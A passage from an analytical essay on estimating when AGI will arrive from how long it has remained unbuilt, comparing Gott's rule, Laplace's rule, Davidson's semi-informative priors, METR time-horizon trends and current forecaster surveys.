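The growth rate matters more than this slip. Turchin quoted two rates, and the later one, 50% growth in five years, means that research doubles about every 8.5 years. He gave a range of five to ten years for the doubling time but based his forecast on the fastest rate.

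| Research doubles every | Even chance of AGI by | 95% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2020 | 2037 |
| 8.5 years | 2024 | 2052 |
| 10 years | 2025 | 2058 |

If AGI is still unbuilt at the end of 2026, none of these forecasts will have clearly failed. Turchin's count in years gave that outcome an 86% probability. His count in research gave it about 22% with a doubling time of five years, or 41% with 8.5 years. The outcome would therefore favour counting in years over counting in research with the five-year doubling time by about four to one, which is only modest evidence.

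### What would end the search

One reader of Turchin's post suggested concluding instead that there is a 95% chance the exponential growth of AI research will have stopped by 2035. It might stop because researchers have built AGI, found good reason to think it impossible, moved on to something more exciting, or run out of resources. A reply added human extinction as another possible reason.

This objection also affects the forecast in years, because that forecast combines the start of the search for AGI, in 1956, with the end of AGI's absence, which will come only if someone builds it. The search could end without success, and the absence did not begin in 1956, since the world had never had AGI. If we apply the rule to the search, there is a 12.5% chance that the search ends within ten years for any reason. Someone who thinks the search is as likely to fail as to succeed should put the chance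 of AGI in that period at about 6%.

Turchin explicitly assumed that AGI is possible. A user can instead give some probability to AGI being impossible. If that probability is 20% in December 2026, the chance of AGI within ten years falls from 12.5% to 10%, and the date by which AGI has an even chance of being built moves from 2096 to 2143. If the probability that AGI is impossible is more than 50%, there is no such date.

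Another reader doubted that the rule works for things that do not yet exist, such as the EmDrive, a proposed engine that would violate conservation of momentum by producing thrust without expelling anything. The rule would imply a 75% chance that someone solves its problems by 2057. Someone replied that the method applies only when people are clearly trying to create something physically possible. This restriction excludes the EmDrive, but the user then needs to know some physics as well as an age.

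Turchin conceded that he was not observing AI research at a random moment. People often ask when AGI will arrive because a new program has impressed them. If such programs tend to appear shortly before AGI does, the rule puts AGI too late. But they can also appear long before AGI. One reader recalled that AI research made many breakthroughs quickly when it was young, because the easy ones were still available, and that people became more optimistic than the evidence warranted. Someone who had used the rule then would have expected AGI much too soon. The timing of the question can bias the forecast either way, and it is hard to tell which without knowing how far away AGI is.

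Counting research instead of years may solve this problem for someone who can treat himself as a randomly chosen AI researcher. The field has grown so much that such a researcher probably works late in its history so far, when many people are asking about AGI. But Turchin pointed out that he was not an AI researcher, so he had little reason to treat himself as one chosen at random.

### When effort keeps doubling

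A better reason for counting research is that more of it may bring AGI sooner. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance per year that someone builds AGI, is proportional to research effort, which doubles every d years. After t years, the hazard rate is k × 2^(t/d), where k is unknown, and the total effort by then is proportional to 2^(t/d) − 1.

If every value of k has equal weight, the survival function falls in proportion to total effort, just as it falls in proportion to age under Gott's rule. The chance that AGI remains unbuilt for another s years is then:

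P(at least s more years) = (2^(t/d) − 1) / (2^((t+s)/d) − 1)

After several doublings, subtracting 1 makes little difference, and the formula approaches 2^(−s/d), which doesn't depend on the elapsed time t. The chance that AGI remains unbuilt then halves every d years, so the median wait is about d, however long researchers have already been trying. Ord gets the same result for exponentially growing hazard rates.

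| Effort doubles every | Median wait, counting from 1956 | Median wait, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Never (constant effort) | 70 years | 14 years |
| 20 years | 18.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 10 years | 9.9 years | 7.0 years |
| 5 years | 5.0 years | 4.5 years |

With constant effort, the two starting dates give median waits 56 years apart. If effort doubles every five years, the difference is about six months, so the starting date hardly matters. But the forecast then depends on the growth rate, which is also uncertain. Davidson found estimates of growth in the number of AI researchers ranging from 3% to 21% per year, which correspond to doubling times of about 23 and 4 years.

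On this model, AGI is like an excited atom with a half-life of d years. Someone who had repeated Turchin's calculation every year since 2015 would always have found that AGI had an even chance of arriving within five years. These repeated forecasts are coherent for the same reason that it is coherent to keep postponing the predicted decay of an atom that has not yet decayed.

The model also assumes that effort keeps growing. If effort instead stayed at its present level, the median wait would be about 1.44 times d, and it would grow by a year for each year that passed without AGI. If all research stopped, AGI would never arrive.

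Davidson rejects this way of counting research because, in the long run, continued failure does not lower the estimated chance of success. If effort grew exponentially without success, the estimated chance of building AGI in the next year would be the same after a million years as after 1,000. He also thinks that each additional researcher usually adds less than the one before. He therefore treats each 1% increase in total research as one attempt, so a year's work counts for less when more work has already been done.

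### Why Laplace's rule is too optimistic

Davidson's report is the most developed attempt to make a reasonable forecast for AGI from how long it has remained unbuilt. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual reports on the resources going into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

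He starts with Laplace's rule of succession. If each year is a trial that could produce AGI, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The chance of 16 more failures is then 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

Applying the rule in 1956, before anyone has started work on AGI, shows the problem. Because Laplace weights every possible chance of success equally, the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of being built in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten. The 91% figure also depends on an arbitrary choice to treat each year as one trial. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with monthly ones.

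Anyone at Dartmouth could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Laplace's rule leaves this out, so under the rule the only evidence against AGI arriving next year is that it has not arrived yet. Davidson argues that because the forecast started with an unjustifiably high probability of success, its probability is still too high after 64 years without AGI.

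### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the trials but lets the user choose four things:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It represents how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried to build it.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance. A smaller number makes the forecast more responsive.
- The start date determines which failures count.
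- The trial definition sets the clock, such as one calendar year or a 1% increase in research.

With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is:

1 / (N + n/v)

If the chance of success starts at 1/100 and 100 trials fail, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/1,100, which Davidson considers too large a change. With ten it falls only to 1/110, which he considers too small a change. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

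With one virtual success, there is a simple formula for the chance of m more failures:

(N − 1 + n) / (N − 1 + n + m)

This matches the gamma formula for unknown rates, with a = 1 and b = N − 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/300 and each trial is one year, the result is the same as if 299 imaginary years of failure had preceded the 70 real ones. The chance that AGI remains unbuilt for ten years after December 2026 is then 369/379, so the chance that someone builds it in that time is about 2.6%.

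| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the first ten years, seen from 1956 | Chance in the ten years after December 2026 | Median date after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 91% | 12.3% | 2097 |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 3095 |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI greatly lower the estimate of someone who first expected it almost immediately. For someone who started with a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, the probability of AGI within ten years falls only from 3.2% to 2.6%, because they already expected it to take a long time.

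Gott's rule is at the extreme end of this scale. As the first-year chance approaches 1, the chance over the next ten years approaches 10/80, or 12.5%, which is Gott's figure. The rule therefore suits someone who was certain in 1956 that AGI would arrive within a year. Davidson raises the same objection to expecting anything that has lasted Y years to last another Y. That expectation fails for a month-old building, as it does for a couple who married a minute ago.

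He adds that half a virtual success would change "another Y years" to "another 2Y years". However, twice the age is the reciprocal of the new hazard rate, while the median wait is three times the age. If we make this change to Gott's rule and count from 1956, the chance of AGI within ten years drops to 6.5% and the median date moves to 2236.

### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson gets his first-trial probability from records of other kinds of achievement. He finds ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop most relevant. He lists 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he settles on a more cautious 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to a 1/300 chance in the first year.

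Mathematicians' record with notable unsolved conjectures suggests a probability of about 1/170 per year. He also reasons that AGI should be less likely in any year than technologies that transform work and society in general. Those are rare enough to give him an upper limit of 1/130. To check this further, he considers about ten transformative technologies that researchers were trying to develop in 2020. He expects fewer than one in twenty of them to succeed within ten years, so he concludes that the annual probability for AGI should be below 1/100.

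Davidson describes all these arguments as fairly weak and favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Across that range, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 varies by a factor of six, even though the 70 years of failure stay the same. He has in effect followed Sober's recommendation to look for data, and the data on other technologies now matter more than how long people have been trying to build AGI.

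### Three clocks for 2036

The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Davidson's second definition treats each 1% increase in the total amount of research as one trial. To represent a typical field, he uses the effective number of researchers in the United States, which grew by about 4.3% per year between 1930 and 2014. AI research has grown by about 11% per year, so AI has about two and a half times as many trials per year. This definition raises his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

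His third clock counts a trial each time the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system grows by 1%. The price of computation has fallen for decades and spending on it has recently risen fast, so he expects many trials by 2036.

| Trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
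| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The computation clock also requires a forecast of spending. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that, so this clock has run faster than Davidson's assumption allowed.

Davidson combines the three clocks by giving each a weight and then lowering the weights of those that had given AGI the highest probability of arriving by 2020. He also assigns a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, which directly addresses one of the assumptions in Turchin's post. He estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%.

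### The objection to constant chances

Each trial in Davidson's model has the same unknown chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, calls this assumption somewhat dubious. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because the earlier research it depends on had not been done. The model must therefore be wrong about the early years, and it uses the failures in those years to estimate the chance of success. (The guide also gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but his best guess is 1/300.)

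Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and offers three replies. One is that a user can start counting later, for example in 1966, if AGI had no chance of being built in the first ten years. This is crude because the chance would rise gradually from zero rather than jump in a single year.

His second reply is a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The chance of completing them all in a given year is very low at first, rises for some decades, and eventually falls slowly. He adjusts the model to keep a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years, as before. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100, because if AGI was almost impossible in the early decades, more of the 25% belongs to the later ones.

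This result holds only for someone who does not know how many achievements remain. Davidson shows how much that number matters with a variation that applies Laplace's rule to each achievement. If one remains after 64 years, the chance of completing it by 2036 is 20%, but if three independent ones remain, the chance of completing all three by then is 0.8%. Someone who follows AI research has some idea of what is still missing, and that knowledge can change the forecast far more than the choice of trial type.

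The third reply is that Davidson's estimate could be made without the trials. He uses them to produce a distribution over how much time or research AGI will take, and he expects any other reasonable distribution with the same inputs to change the figure for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He admits that his argument for this is not conclusive. The argument also assumes that there is no reason to single out particular years. His model cannot represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after, though someone who can measure progress towards AGI may have good reason to believe something like that.

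### Whether AGI has a time scale

Caves would restrict Gott's rule to processes with no identifiable time scale. The search for AGI has several possible time scales, including the decades that other ambitious research has taken and the time it takes research effort to double. None is decisive, because AGI may be harder than the achievements on Davidson's list, and nobody knows how much effort it requires. In 1970 or 1990, a forecaster could reasonably have said that nobody knew even a rough time scale.

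Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) use this ignorance differently in *Predicting AGI*. They forecast when researchers will have a clear path to AGI, a moment they compare to a plane starting to taxi towards the runway. They use a Pareto distribution, the family to which Gott's rule belongs, and justify it partly by Laplace's rule with an unknown constant hazard rate. The change of target is sensible, because elapsed time is most useful while nobody can tell how much work remains. Once the path is clear, the remaining work and the rate of progress are better guides than the time already elapsed.

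Davidson similarly says that his method is not useful when someone can measure how far a project has come toward its goal and how fast it is progressing, as engineers could with the number of transistors on a chip.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures one kind of progress by estimating each system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, although METR later corrected some recent values downwards by up to 20%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, April 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

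An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours, it will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the summer of 2028. If it doubles every seven months, as METR estimated it did from 2019 to 2025, it will reach 2,000 hours in the spring of 2030. Unlike a prediction from Gott's rule, neither date depends on when AI research began.

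These are not forecasts of AGI. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, the trend may not continue, and nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI. A system could also do a year's software work and still fail at other cognitive tasks. But Caves's condition concerns only whether there is an identifiable time scale, and a capability that doubles within months provides one. Ignoring it and using 70 years instead is like estimating an atom's remaining life from its age when its decay rate is known.

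### How far current forecasts differ

People who use this kind of evidence still disagree widely. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a much later date from a panel of experts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Together these answers imply a roughly 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

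Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The institute's panel had to predict when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The first Metaculus question sets a much lower standard. Davidson's definition requires a program to match any human at virtually any cognitive task without costing more than the human. A forecaster could accept an early date for one of these and a late date for another without contradiction.

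| Forecast | Gott's rule from 1956, same date | Gott's rule from 2012, same date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI: 50% by August 2028 | 2% | 11% |
| Metaculus, first general AI system: 50% by October 2032 | 8% | 29% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: about 40% by 2050 | 26% | 63% |

Gott's rule gives weakly general AI and a program that surpasses every human at everything the same chance of being built in the next ten years, as long as neither exists yet and the search for both began in 1956. It does this even though the harder milestone cannot come before the easier one. Davidson's method can give them different chances, but only if the user chooses different first-trial probabilities, and Davidson acknowledges that his own judgments may be too rough to reflect small changes in the definition.

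### What the 70 years can still show

The elapsed time remains useful as a check on forecasts that rest on little else. With yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 cannot be higher than 12.5%, however optimistic the user was at the start. A much higher forecast therefore needs another basis, such as the growth in research and computing power or the abilities of recent systems. On this model, each year of failure makes success in the next year less likely, so the long history of research is not a reason to think AGI is near.

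The 70 years of failed attempts also give sceptics little support. Davidson is suspicious of the argument that AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon because people have failed to build it for so long. In his model, a chance below about 5% by 2036 comes mainly from a low first-trial probability. Someone who starts at 1/1,000 puts the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 at 0.9%, but would have said 1.0% for the first ten years of research. That person would have been almost as sceptical in 1956, so defending the low estimate requires an argument that AGI is exceptionally hard to build.
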